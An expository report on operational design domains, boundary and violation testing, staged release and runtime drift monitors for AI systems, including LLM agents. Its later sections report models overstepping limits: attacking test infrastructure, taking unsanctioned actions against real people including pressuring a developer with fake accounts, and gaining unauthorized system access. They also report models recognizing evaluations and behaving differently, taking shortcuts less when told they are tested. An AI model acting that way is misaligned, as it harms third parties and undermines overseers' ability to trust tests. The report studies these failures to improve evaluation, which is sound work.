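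For railways, the German standards body DIN published *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* in 2025. It uses the same three groups of attributes as ISO and adds a lifecycle that runs from the operating concept through risk analysis to monitoring in service. Its worked examples are obstacle detection, visual inspection of trains and remote driving. It gives no ODD for any actual route, so operators can use its vocabulary but still have to choose the limits themselves. It also sets no requirements for safety functions such as detecting people in a hazardous area.

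These limits are easiest to choose where someone controls the surroundings. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that inspects photographs of welds. Experts limited the image brightness and allowed the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted by up to 5 millimetres. A factory can fix the camera and the lamp to stay within those limits. The paper, by engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom, also warns that retraining a model after its data drift means revising the ODD, which is slow and expensive. That gives a team a reason to leave an outdated ODD in place.

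### Extending the ODD to general AI systems

The attributes for roads and railways are of little use for a language model. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed five categories to replace them:

- the application, such as health or law
- the people involved, including users, data labellers and those whose data the system uses
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system or its interface where a hazard arises
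- protected characteristics, such as race or disability
- assets, such as data, money and computing power

Assessors consider how these categories could combine to cause harm and record each hazard with an entry for every category. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the application is health, the vector is the training data and the protected characteristic is race. The hazard is that a skin-cancer classifier trained on too few images of darker skin misses cancers in patients with darker skin. Assessors then rate the risk by its probability and severity, although Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the probability.

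Khlaaf's method records where harm could arise but doesn't produce numerical limits. The category "health", for example, has no boundary that software could check, so developers still have to turn each hazard into a limit or a safeguard.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, come closer to a specification that someone can test. In this working draft, they propose that a bank keep a profile for each deployed agent, including the model version, harness, tools, credentials and owner. The scope of the profile's claim is

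S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C).

- T is the level of autonomy, from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval inside limits that software enforces.
- O is the ODD, which covers the use, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure.
- A⁺ and A⁻ are the permitted and prohibited classes of action. There are 12 classes, ordered mainly by how hard an action is to reverse.
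- C is the set of controls around the agent, such as spending caps and approval steps.

One example profile covers an agent that deals with problem payments. It may read, analyse, draft and write internal notes, but it may not move money or contact anyone outside the bank. A person must approve every material action, which puts the agent at T2. The profile also lists changes that invalidate the claim. When the supplier releases a new model version, the bank suspends the profile until someone has retested the agent.

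Under 10 CFR 50.59, Millstone's staff had to notice changes themselves. The profile's list is machine-readable, so software can detect some changes for the bank, but only those that someone thought to list.

The profile has to reflect how people actually work with the agent. If approval logs show that staff accept nearly everything without looking, Hsu and colleagues would move the agent from T2 to T3, whatever its settings. Each material entry has a label for its source: a measurement, the deployed configuration, a signed document or the owner's word. An entry with no evidence is marked as absent. These labels matter because a bank can issue the lowest level of profile without running any tests.

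### A register for one agent

A team can start with something simpler, a register with one row for each environment assumption. Suppose an online furniture shop uses an agent to answer customers' emails about returns. The agent can look up an order, reply to the sender and propose a refund, which an employee must approve. The figures in this example are invented.

| Parameter | Permitted range | Reason | Claim that depends on it | How the shop observes it | Owner | On exit |
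|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of conversation | Up to 30 messages in English or 15 in German | Tests stopped there | At least 98% of refund proposals are correct | Software counts messages | Lead developer | An employee takes over |
| Customer's language | English or German, ignoring short quotations | Test emails used only these languages | At least 98% of refund proposals are correct | A language detector checks each email | Head of customer service | An employee answers the email |
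| Connected tools | Order lookup, reply to sender, refund proposal | Developers tested only these three together | Customer data goes only to that customer | Software checks the tool list at every start | Platform engineer | The agent does not start |
| Refund policy | Same text as on the shop's website | The agent relies on its own copy | At least 98% of refund proposals are correct | Software compares the two texts every hour | Finance manager | The agent stops proposing refunds |
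| Reviewers' attention | Reviewers catch at least 90% of wrong proposals | The shop tolerates two wrong payments per 1,000 proposals | At most two wrong refunds are paid per 1,000 proposals | Reviewers receive 20 planted errors a month | Finance manager | A second employee checks every refund |

In the first row, the permitted conversation length depends on the language. The limits show where the evidence stops, which may be well before the agent starts making more mistakes. If the shop wants longer conversations, its developers can run longer tests and change the limits.

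The last claim depends on the other assumptions as well as its own. If 2% of proposals are wrong and reviewers miss 10% of those, the shop wrongly pays 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2% of proposals, or two per 1,000. If reviewers miss half, it wrongly pays ten per 1,000, even though the agent's error rate is still 2%.

Nobody can observe attention directly. Approval times give a hint, but a reviewer can stare at a screen for a minute without reading it. So, as Hsu and colleagues suggest, the shop occasionally adds a wrong proposal, stops it before any money moves, and records whether the reviewer noticed.

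With only 20 planted errors a month, each month's result is uncertain. If the shop declared an exit whenever reviewers caught fewer than 18, a team that really catches 90% would fail in about 32% of months. With a threshold of 16, that team would fail in only about 4% of months, but a team that catches just 70% would pass in about 24%. The shop has to accept more false alarms, accept more missed exits, or plant more errors, which takes up reviewers' time. The planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Hsu and colleagues add that such tests need safeguards so that employers don't use them to punish staff.

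Each row needs an owner who would learn of a change. The finance manager, for example, would know about a new refund policy before the lead developer. If that manager leaves, the shop has to name someone else, or the row will soon become unreliable.

### When nobody can specify the domain

Developers often use machine learning because they can't write down the domain. Nobody can list every way a pedestrian might look, so developers train a model on examples. If they can't specify what the model must recognize, a written ODD may only appear to be complete.

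In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) make a related criticism. People write an ODD in terms of roads, rain and pedestrians, but a model processes arrays of numbers, so conditions that are hard for people, such as fog, may not be the ones that are hard for the model. In one of their examples, an image recognizer labelled street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

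Ryan and McDermid argue that a more detailed ODD and more training data would at best close a few more gaps, and might create false confidence. They would use the human description to design the model, then investigate the model itself to find where it works. Developers could put safeguards around the gaps and retrain only for serious ones they can't handle another way. Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible this is, partly because someone has to translate the model's internal representation into real-world conditions.

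Ryan and McDermid are right that writing an ODD does not make a model work throughout it. But if the ODD covers ordinary city streets, it includes street art, so mistaking street art for a bus is a design error rather than a departure from the ODD. A written boundary makes it possible to distinguish these two kinds of failure. It also gives testers an area to search for the gaps that concern Ryan and McDermid.

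One response is to derive the boundary from data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start with recorded conditions that belong in the ODD, such as combinations of altitude and speed. Around each record xᵢ they place a smooth hill whose height at a new condition x is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ)).

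The height is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 further away. The matrix Σᵢ sets the width of the hill, which is greater where records are close together. The method combines the hills as

α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x)).

If two records each give a height of 0.6, the combined value is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A condition is inside the ODD if this value reaches a threshold, which developers set using records they held back. If they also have records of conditions that must stay outside the ODD, the method narrows nearby hills until the values for those conditions fall below a lower limit.

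Christensen and colleagues tested this on two collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres, whose intended domains they already knew. They chose thresholds meant to exclude no more than 10% of conditions like those in the records. More than 99% of the conditions the method accepted were inside the known domain. But it accepted only 59% of the test conditions inside that domain for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the records did not cover large parts of the domain.

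The method was much better at leaving holes in the domain than a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the records. In another test, the researchers cut a region out of the vertical system's data. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of held-out points in that region, while the new method accepted 4.2%. After the researchers marked points in the region as outside the domain, the new method's rate fell to 0.55%.

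This only partly answers Ryan and McDermid, because the boundary describes the data and not the model's performance. As Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, the boundary includes unsafe conditions that appear in the records and excludes safe ones that don't. They present the method as an aid to expert judgement. The method also needs conditions expressed as numbers, which is easier for an aircraft's altitude than for the meaning of a customer's email.

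A general-purpose model has no single use for which anyone could write an ODD. Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and they have no certificate for a "generic" vehicle. By the same reasoning, a shop can show that a language model is safe for processing returns without showing that it is safe for every task, but the shop's own tests have to support that claim.

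Assessing each use separately takes a lot of work when there are thousands of them. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees at the bank BNY are building agents on a shared platform. They suggest a profile for such a platform that limits every agent's autonomy, blocks some actions in software and keeps each session within its authorized data. Each agent's profile can then rely on the platform's, which saves work, but a breach of the platform's autonomy limit invalidates every profile that relies on it.

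Developers can also list the actions they exclude. They may not be able to predict every email that a returns agent will receive, but they can forbid the agent to change bank details and give it no tool for doing so. This limit holds however strange the email is. But exclusions cover only the dangers someone has thought of, and several agents can get around them by working together. One might retrieve data, another prepare a payment and a third submit it, although none of them could do all three alone.

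It makes sense to document actions and inputs differently. A short list of permitted actions can be complete, because software can block everything else. Since no list can cover every permitted input to a language model, the input list should include the ranges that developers have tested, the known exclusions, and what happens to all other inputs.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act legally requires some of this documentation for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. The provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, must define the system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. The instructions for use must give the system's tested accuracy, known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and the human oversight the system needs.

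The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. If the lift in the earlier example fell under these rules, its maker would have to consider that tenants might load it with paper.

The deployer, which uses the system professionally, must follow the instructions, monitor how the system works and suspend use if it may present a serious risk. A deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This would apply to a company that used a general chatbot to rank job applicants.

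Under separate duties that began to apply on 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models must tell companies that build on their models what tasks each model is intended for and what kinds of system can include it. The furniture shop's agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the Act would not require a register like the one above.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers and deployers should check the current text of the Act before relying on any of these dates.

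Aviation follows a separate route, and EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act's high-risk requirements.

Even when the duties apply, a provider can meet them with much less detail than the register contains. Hsu and colleagues point out that the Act requires human oversight without defining levels of autonomy, and doesn't measure how reliably a deployed agent works. An instruction that "a competent person must review each decision" could satisfy a lawyer, but the finance manager wouldn't learn from it how many planted errors that person should catch.

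## Testing at the edge of the envelope and beyond it

Most limits in the furniture shop's register mark the point where the developers stopped testing. A range of up to 30 messages therefore means only that the agent did well in the conversations they tried within that range. The strength of this evidence depends on how many conversations they tried and how they chose them.

### What a clean record proves

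Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time, solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 clean trials it is 0.1%, and a single failure would raise it to about 0.16%.

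The calculation assumes that the testers notice every failure. If an automated judge misses half of them, the bound when no failures are recorded doubles to 0.2%.

Requiring zero failures also rules out many good systems. A system that fails on 0.05% of cases would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time. If its developers correct the case that failed, they need fresh trials to apply the 3/n bound, because rerunning the old ones would test the system on cases it has now been fitted to.

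The bound applies only to the distribution the testers sampled. If some situations are up to ten times as frequent in deployment as in the tests, reweighting the test results to match deployment gives none of them a weight above 10, so the failure rate could be up to ten times the original bound, or 1%.

For example, suppose 30 of the shop's 3,000 test emails came from customers disputing a card charge, and the agent handled every email correctly. In January, disputes rise from 1% of emails to 10%. Thirty trials without a failure can only bound the failure rate on disputes at about 10%, so the agent could now be failing on disputes in as many as about 1% of all emails.

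Tests put no bound on the failure rate in a situation they don't include. If 2% of real emails come from relatives returning furniture after a death, and no test email did, the agent could fail on every such email.

### Covering the stated domain

Software testers often divide the inputs into classes and try a few cases from each combination. This finds errors well, but the pass rate depends on the mix of cases, as the error rate did for emergency and intensive-care patients. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a program for telling cats from dogs that scores 94% or 86% depending on the tester's mix of pictures, and 90.7% with the mix found in Germany.

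Wiesbrock therefore models the operational design domain as a probability distribution, using automatic trains as the main example. The method has four steps:

1. List what can occur, such as signals, weather and people near the track, and divide each property into classes, such as weak and strong wind. Each combination of classes is one kind of situation.
2. Estimate how often each class occurs and describe how the classes depend on each other (there are fewer pedestrians on rainy days, for instance). Software then calculates a probability for every combination.
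3. Draw situations at random with those probabilities, and choose specific values within each class to make a test that someone can run.
4. Continue until there are enough tests for the required failure rate and confidence.

For the last step, let p₀ be the highest tolerable failure rate and p the lower rate that the developers expect. The number of tests must be at least

n = (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)².

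Here α is the accepted chance of rejecting a system that fails at rate p, and β is the chance of accepting one that fails at rate p₀. Each z is the point on the normal curve for that chance, which is 1.645 for 5%. If p₀ is 0.1%, p is 0.05% and both chances are 5%, the formula gives 31,500 tests. This is about ten times the 3,000 clean trials, but a system that fails at 0.05% would now usually pass.

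Ideally, testers would keep subdividing the classes until all cases within a class were about equally likely to fail. Wiesbrock concedes that this can hardly be done systematically, but reports that even a rough distribution worked much better than choosing combinations evenly. Testers can also reweight old results to match the model.

The estimated frequencies are also assumptions about the environment, and they can be wrong. But once someone has written them down, the shop can compare them with its own email logs.

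An average over the whole domain can also hide a dangerous part of it. Wiesbrock imagines a train that misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin once in 50 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million. The system would meet a limit of about that size even though it misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. Testers need a separate sample and a separate bound for each group that the limit is meant to protect.

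Testers also need to look for rare situations deliberately. A situation that occurs once in 10,000 cases has only a 26% chance of appearing at all in 3,000 random tests.

### At the limits, and for longer

A boundary test runs the system just inside a limit, at the limit and just outside it. The guarantee should hold inside the limit, and beyond it the system should do what its specification requires, such as stopping or handing control to a person.

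The shuttle bus described earlier is allowed to drive at up to 40 km/h, but only 25 km/h once rain exceeds 2 mm per hour. Its testers should try 40 km/h in rain of exactly 2 mm per hour, then 25 and 26 km/h at 2.1 mm per hour. They should also let the rain cross 2 mm per hour while the bus is moving at 40 km/h, because the bus can't slow to 25 km/h instantly, and tests at fixed combinations of speed and rain would miss that problem.

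Testers have to account for sensor error when they choose test points. If the rain gauge can be wrong by 0.5 mm, the bus may treat 2.4 mm as 1.9 mm, so they have to check the higher speed in somewhat heavier rain than the rule allows.

An endurance test runs the system without a restart for longer than anyone expects to use it. Many short tests are no substitute. If the chance of failure in the hth hour of a run is h in 100,000, a hundred one-hour runs have about a 0.1% chance of showing a failure, whereas one 100-hour run has about a 5% chance.

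Testers learn more if they also record a quantity that changes before the system fails, as the Israelis did with the shift of the Patriot's range gate. Developers could give an agent an instruction at the start of a long task, then create a situation every hour in which the agent could break it. If the agent stops following the instruction after the software has summarized its earlier work, they know to look for the cause in the summary.

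Testing an agent on a task that lasts weeks also takes weeks, and a new version of the model may come out before the test ends. Developers can save time by starting from a saved record of a long session. But if another model produced the record, the agent under test continues from a history it might never have created itself.

### Breaking one assumption at a time

In a violation test, engineers take the system outside its envelope. They violate one assumption about the environment in increasing steps while keeping the other conditions within their assumed ranges. At each step, they check whether the guarantee still holds, whether any person or monitor detects that the system has left its envelope, and whether the fallback works.

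The shop might extend its English conversations from 30 messages to 45, 60 and 90. Suppose the share of correct refund proposals falls from 98% to 97%, 95% and 91%. The agent degrades gradually, so a conversation that runs slightly over the limit does little damage, and the shop has time to respond.

Suppose instead that the share stays at 98% up to 80 messages and falls to 70% at 81, because the software then replaces the early messages with a summary. Tests at 45 and 60 messages would have made the agent look robust. After an abrupt failure, the shop should search for the drop between the last good result and the first bad one, set the limit well below it, and have software enforce that limit.

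Testing one violation at a time makes the cause of a failure clear but can miss failures that come from a combination, such as the Patriot's fast targets and long running times. The five assumptions in the shop's register form ten pairs, which is a manageable number to test. Twenty assumptions would form 190, so testers would have to start with pairs that could plausibly affect each other.

The task itself can also violate a design assumption. Agents usually get tasks that someone believes are possible, but UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, misconfigured a cybersecurity test so that it was impossible to solve. The model being tested wrote and ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into the institute's testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a published account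 of the model's tests and risks, has a section on impossible tasks, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Tests that a model recognizes

All of these methods depend on the system behaving the same way in tests as in use. Engineers seldom need to state this assumption for a pump, which works the same way on a test rig as in a plant. But a language model can detect signs of a test in the text it receives. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems, warns that a model that can both deceive and recognize tests could appear benign during an evaluation and behave differently afterwards.

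UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, is based on tests of models before their release. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reports the figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic also found, in its own tests, that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than the company's other recent models. Anthropic said this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed as a limitation that models might recognize tests more often than the company believed.

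The possibility of a test came up in 96% of runs, but that does not establish that the model concluded it was in a test or acted differently as a result. There is also no matching figure for ordinary use. The tests are representative in this respect if the model has the same suspicion in 96% of its everyday tasks, but if it has it in 5% of them, almost all the test runs took place under a condition that is rare in use.

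Suppose a model with the same rate of suspicion passed 3,000 runs without misbehaving. It would have voiced no suspicion in only about 120 of them, so the 3/n bound on its rate of misbehavior when it suspects no test would be 3/120, or 2.5%, instead of 0.1%. The number of runs in which it suspected nothing may be even lower, since Anthropic noted that an earlier model, Mythos 5, did not always put its awareness of tests into words.

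To detect unspoken awareness of a test, Anthropic has an investigator review each test record using tools for interpreting the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test seems to have shaped a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. This measure addresses the question more directly than the 96% figure, but cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how large the effect on behaviour was or whether it made the model act better or worse.

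One outside experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), did measure an effect. It tested Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, on a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the share only from 57% to 53%.

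The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers one task. Telling a model that someone is measuring its behaviour is a much stronger cue than the model's own suspicion, and may work partly as a hint to behave well. But the result shows that developers can't assume the effect is small.

Recognizing a test can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026 the institute asked Mythos 5, which had access to the real internet, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes.

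The institute's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. That seems right, because a model that wrongly dismisses real people as simulated during a test could make the same mistake in deployment.

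Developers can mislead a model in this way by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. The testers also assumed that there was no access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

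Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this came from improved training or from awareness of being evaluated. Testers could help separate the two with a violation test, running the same tasks with and without signs of a test and comparing the results. Removing every sign is difficult, so Anthropic has also studied what happens when it suppresses the internal activity associated with recognizing a test, according to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. Outside evaluators can't do this without access to the model's internals, which Apollo Research argues they need.

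### Staged release as a test

In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a small group, monitors the results, and gradually adds users. The early users bring real tasks, files and colleagues, which removes some of the artificial signs of a test. OpenAI's limited internal use of its long-running model exposed failures that its evaluations had missed.

Early use can also measure things that laboratory tests can't, because the results depend on what people ask for. Fable 5.2, for example, has filters that block risky requests about cybersecurity and biology. In early testing across three of its products, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, Pogorelec reports. This drop doesn't show whether the filters let more dangerous requests through, although Anthropic considers them as robust as before.

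Anthropic reported that customers with early access to Fable 5, an earlier model, ran their own tests on it. Such tests add variety, but a model may recognize a customer's benchmark as easily as a developer's. Customers' ordinary work with a model is better evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognize a test.

A small group of early users will miss most rare failures. Suppose 200 users each give an agent 50 tasks. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of appearing in those 10,000 tasks. After general release, at ten million tasks a month, it would occur about 100 times a month.

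For problems that depend on the person, the sample is 200 users, not 10,000 tasks. If none of the 200 has such a problem, up to 1.5% of all users still might, or 15,000 in a million. Even this bound assumes that the 200 were chosen at random, and early users rarely are. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organizations have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2. This sensibly keeps a powerful tool from most people who would misuse it, but a trouble-free period among approved organizations is little evidence of how the public would use the model.

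A two-week trial can't show what happens in the third month, when users may trust the agent more and check it less. Some failures occur only once a system is widely used, because criminals have little reason to study an agent with 200 users.

Developers can reduce these gaps by choosing early users whose cases the tests didn't cover. The shop could start with some of its German-speaking customers and its longest disputes instead of asking for volunteers. It also needs someone to check a sample of the agent's work, since customers may not notice a wrong refund in their favour.

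The 3/n bound can also guide the size of each step. If n tasks pass without a failure, and the next users resemble the last, the expected number of failures in the next 10n tasks could be as high as 30. If the shop doubles the number of tasks instead, the upper limit is 6. The larger step may be acceptable while an employee approves every refund. But if the agent could pay customers directly, the shop would have to ask how many of 30 wrong payments it could recover.

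## Detecting an envelope exit during operation

Conditions keep changing after a staged release ends. A runtime monitor is a component that checks during operation whether the environment assumptions still hold. A very simple monitor would have been enough for the Patriot battery at Dhahran. Its clock already counted the time since the last start, so once someone had worked out a safe limit on running time, the program could have warned the crew when the battery reached it.

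### Range checks on stated parameters

A range check raises an alarm when a measured quantity falls outside the limits in the ODD. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one for software that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. It checks six numbers for the aircraft's position and attitude, which instruments such as GPS would supply in flight. For example, the distance to the runway must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles, and the aircraft may roll at most 10 degrees either way.

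Rules like these are short and explicit, so engineers can verify them. But a range check covers only the conditions that someone has listed and a sensor can measure. The ODD for the landing software also required clear daylight without fog or rain. The image records contained no weather data, so the monitor would have accepted an aircraft in thick fog if its position and attitude were within limits.

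The researchers also applied the rules to the 12,212 training images. Only 64% lay within the six limits, and the researchers removed the rest before training the model.

### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor measures how much the input differs from the training data, without needing a list of conditions, and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. For the landing images, Dario and colleagues measured brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edge detail and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are). They fitted a curve to each property's values across the training images and set cut-offs to exclude the extremes. An image triggers the alarm if any of its four values falls beyond a cut-off. Fog or a dirty lens will often trigger it, but a lorry parked on the runway probably won't, because it hardly changes the picture as a whole.

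The landing study also monitored a set of internal numbers that the model computes for each image just before it gives its answer. The researchers collected these numbers for training images that the model had handled correctly, sorted them into groups and drew a box around each group. In use, the monitor triggers the alarm when the numbers fall outside every box. It misses any error in which the internal numbers look like those behind a correct answer.

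Dario and colleagues tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of runways that were not in the training data. With no monitor, the model made a mistake on about one image in five, by a strict standard for locating the runway. The figures below are shares of all images:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Range check | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
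| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model's internal numbers | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors caught 48% of the model's errors, but they also rejected 39% of its correct results. That left 59% of the images for the software to use, and the model was still wrong on about 18% of those. Rejecting images at random would have left the error rate at 20%, so the monitors did only slightly better than chance. The monitor of internal numbers was the most selective, since the model had got 38% of the images it rejected wrong, compared with 22% for the range check.

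This comparison is a little unfair because the range check is meant to keep the software inside the conditions that its evidence covers, whether or not the model would have worked outside them.

The ranking changed when the researchers degraded the images with blur, fog, noise or extra brightness. With the heaviest noise, the model failed on 82% of images. The monitor for unfamiliar images rejected every one, while the monitor of internal numbers caught only 6% of the errors. But the monitor for unfamiliar images also rejected nearly every image with light noise, including the 68% that the model got right. Under medium blur of one kind, it caught only 16% of errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good results for safety-critical use.

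### Why most alarms can be false

A detector of rare exits has the same weakness as a medical test for a rare disease: most of its alarms can be false. Suppose one input in 1,000 lies outside the envelope, and the detector flags 95% of those but also 5% of ordinary inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 lie outside, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary ones. The share of alarms that are right is

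95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%.

Someone would have to check about 53 false alarms for every real one, and would probably stop taking alarms seriously. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about 0.1% of ordinary inputs.

Waiting for several alarms in a row helps rule out false ones if exits last long enough, as when fog affects many camera frames in succession. If alarms were independent, three false ones in a row would occur about once in 8,000 sets of three ordinary frames, while the detector would flag all of the first three foggy frames 86% of the time. But false alarms are rarely independent, because a shadow that triggers one in one frame will probably trigger another in the next.

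Real detectors are often worse than the one in this example. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 methods for telling unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones. When set to classify 95% of one group correctly, every method misclassified at least 64.4% of the other. If one input in 1,000 were unfamiliar, fewer than 1% of alarms would be correct. This benchmark is unusually hard, though. One model with an error rate of 65.0% on it averaged 21.2% on other datasets.

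Developers can't choose a detector by its average performance alone. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared detectors across 17 kinds of images, and the one with the lowest average error had an error of 96% in its worst case. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a set of 3.1 million images for testing detectors, found that methods with an AUC above 90% can still produce many false alarms at the high detection rates that safety requires.

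### Tests for change across a stream of data

Some exits involve no unusual input. When card disputes at the furniture shop rise in January, each email still looks familiar. To notice the change, software has to compare a batch of recent inputs with a reference batch, usually from the period when the developers tested the system.

A common choice is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which works on one number per input, such as the length of an email. For every value x, let F_ref(x) and F_new(x) be the shares of the two batches at or below x. The test takes the largest gap between them,

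D = max |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|,

and raises an alarm if D is above a threshold. For large batches of m and n inputs, the threshold is a constant multiplied by √((m + n) / (mn)), as Real Statistics' *Basic Concepts* explains. The constant is 1.358 for a 5% chance of a false alarm.

The threshold is 1.358 × √0.02, or about 0.19, with 100 emails in each batch, and about 0.019 with 10,000 in each. Suppose 40% of the reference emails have at most 100 words, and the largest gap is at that length. If the share rises to 55%, D is 0.15, which is too small to raise an alarm with 100 emails per batch. If it rises to only 42%, D is 0.02, which is enough to raise an alarm with 10,000 per batch.

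A small business can miss a serious shift, while a large one gets alarms about trivial ones, because the threshold reflects only how big a gap chance could produce. The business also has to decide how big a gap would matter.

Running many tests also makes false alarms more likely. If a hospital tested each of the 66 inputs of the second Epic sepsis model at the 5% level, and the tests were independent, it would have a 97% chance of at least one false alarm each time it ran them. The usual correction divides the 5% by 66. For batches of 100 patients, this raises the threshold from 0.19 to 0.28, so the hospital would miss more real shifts.

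*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) reduced the number of tests by testing the probabilities that a classifier gave to ten possible answers instead of every pixel of an image. This worked best of the methods compared, detecting 47% of simulated shifts from 100 images and 79% from 10,000. But when a shift affected only one image in ten, the detection rate from 100 images was 25%, compared with 64% when it affected all of them.

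Collecting enough data to detect a change takes time. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario. When they artificially raised the proportion of men, their detector never detected the change from 500 images. With 4,000 images, it detected the change once the increase reached 40%. They note that a small provider could need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

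The reference batch also has to stay fixed. If the shop compared 10,000 emails each week with 10,000 from the week before, a drift of one percentage point a week could continue for a year without setting off an alarm.

A language-model service can change even when its users' messages stay the same. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the change may be in the model, its tools, its document retrieval system, or its refusal rules. A test on incoming messages would miss all of these. For agents, the useful data to test may be the sequence of actions within a single session, which OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model examines.

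### Why a change in inputs is not the same as harm

Rabanser and colleagues' test detected a difference between the training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that was supposedly split at random. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. The difference was real (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but a follow-up check found that it did not harm the classifier.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, produced harmless changes of this kind on purpose. They used two models that look for diseases in chest X-rays. Each model turns an image into a list h of 1,024 numbers, and its last layer computes the outputs as Wh + b, where W and b are fixed. A change δ for which Wδ = 0 has no effect on the outputs, because

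W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b.

The last layer has only 18 outputs, so h can move in more than a thousand independent directions without affecting any of them. The researchers moved it in such a direction by three amounts in each model. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six cases, and a monitor of the outputs raised none.
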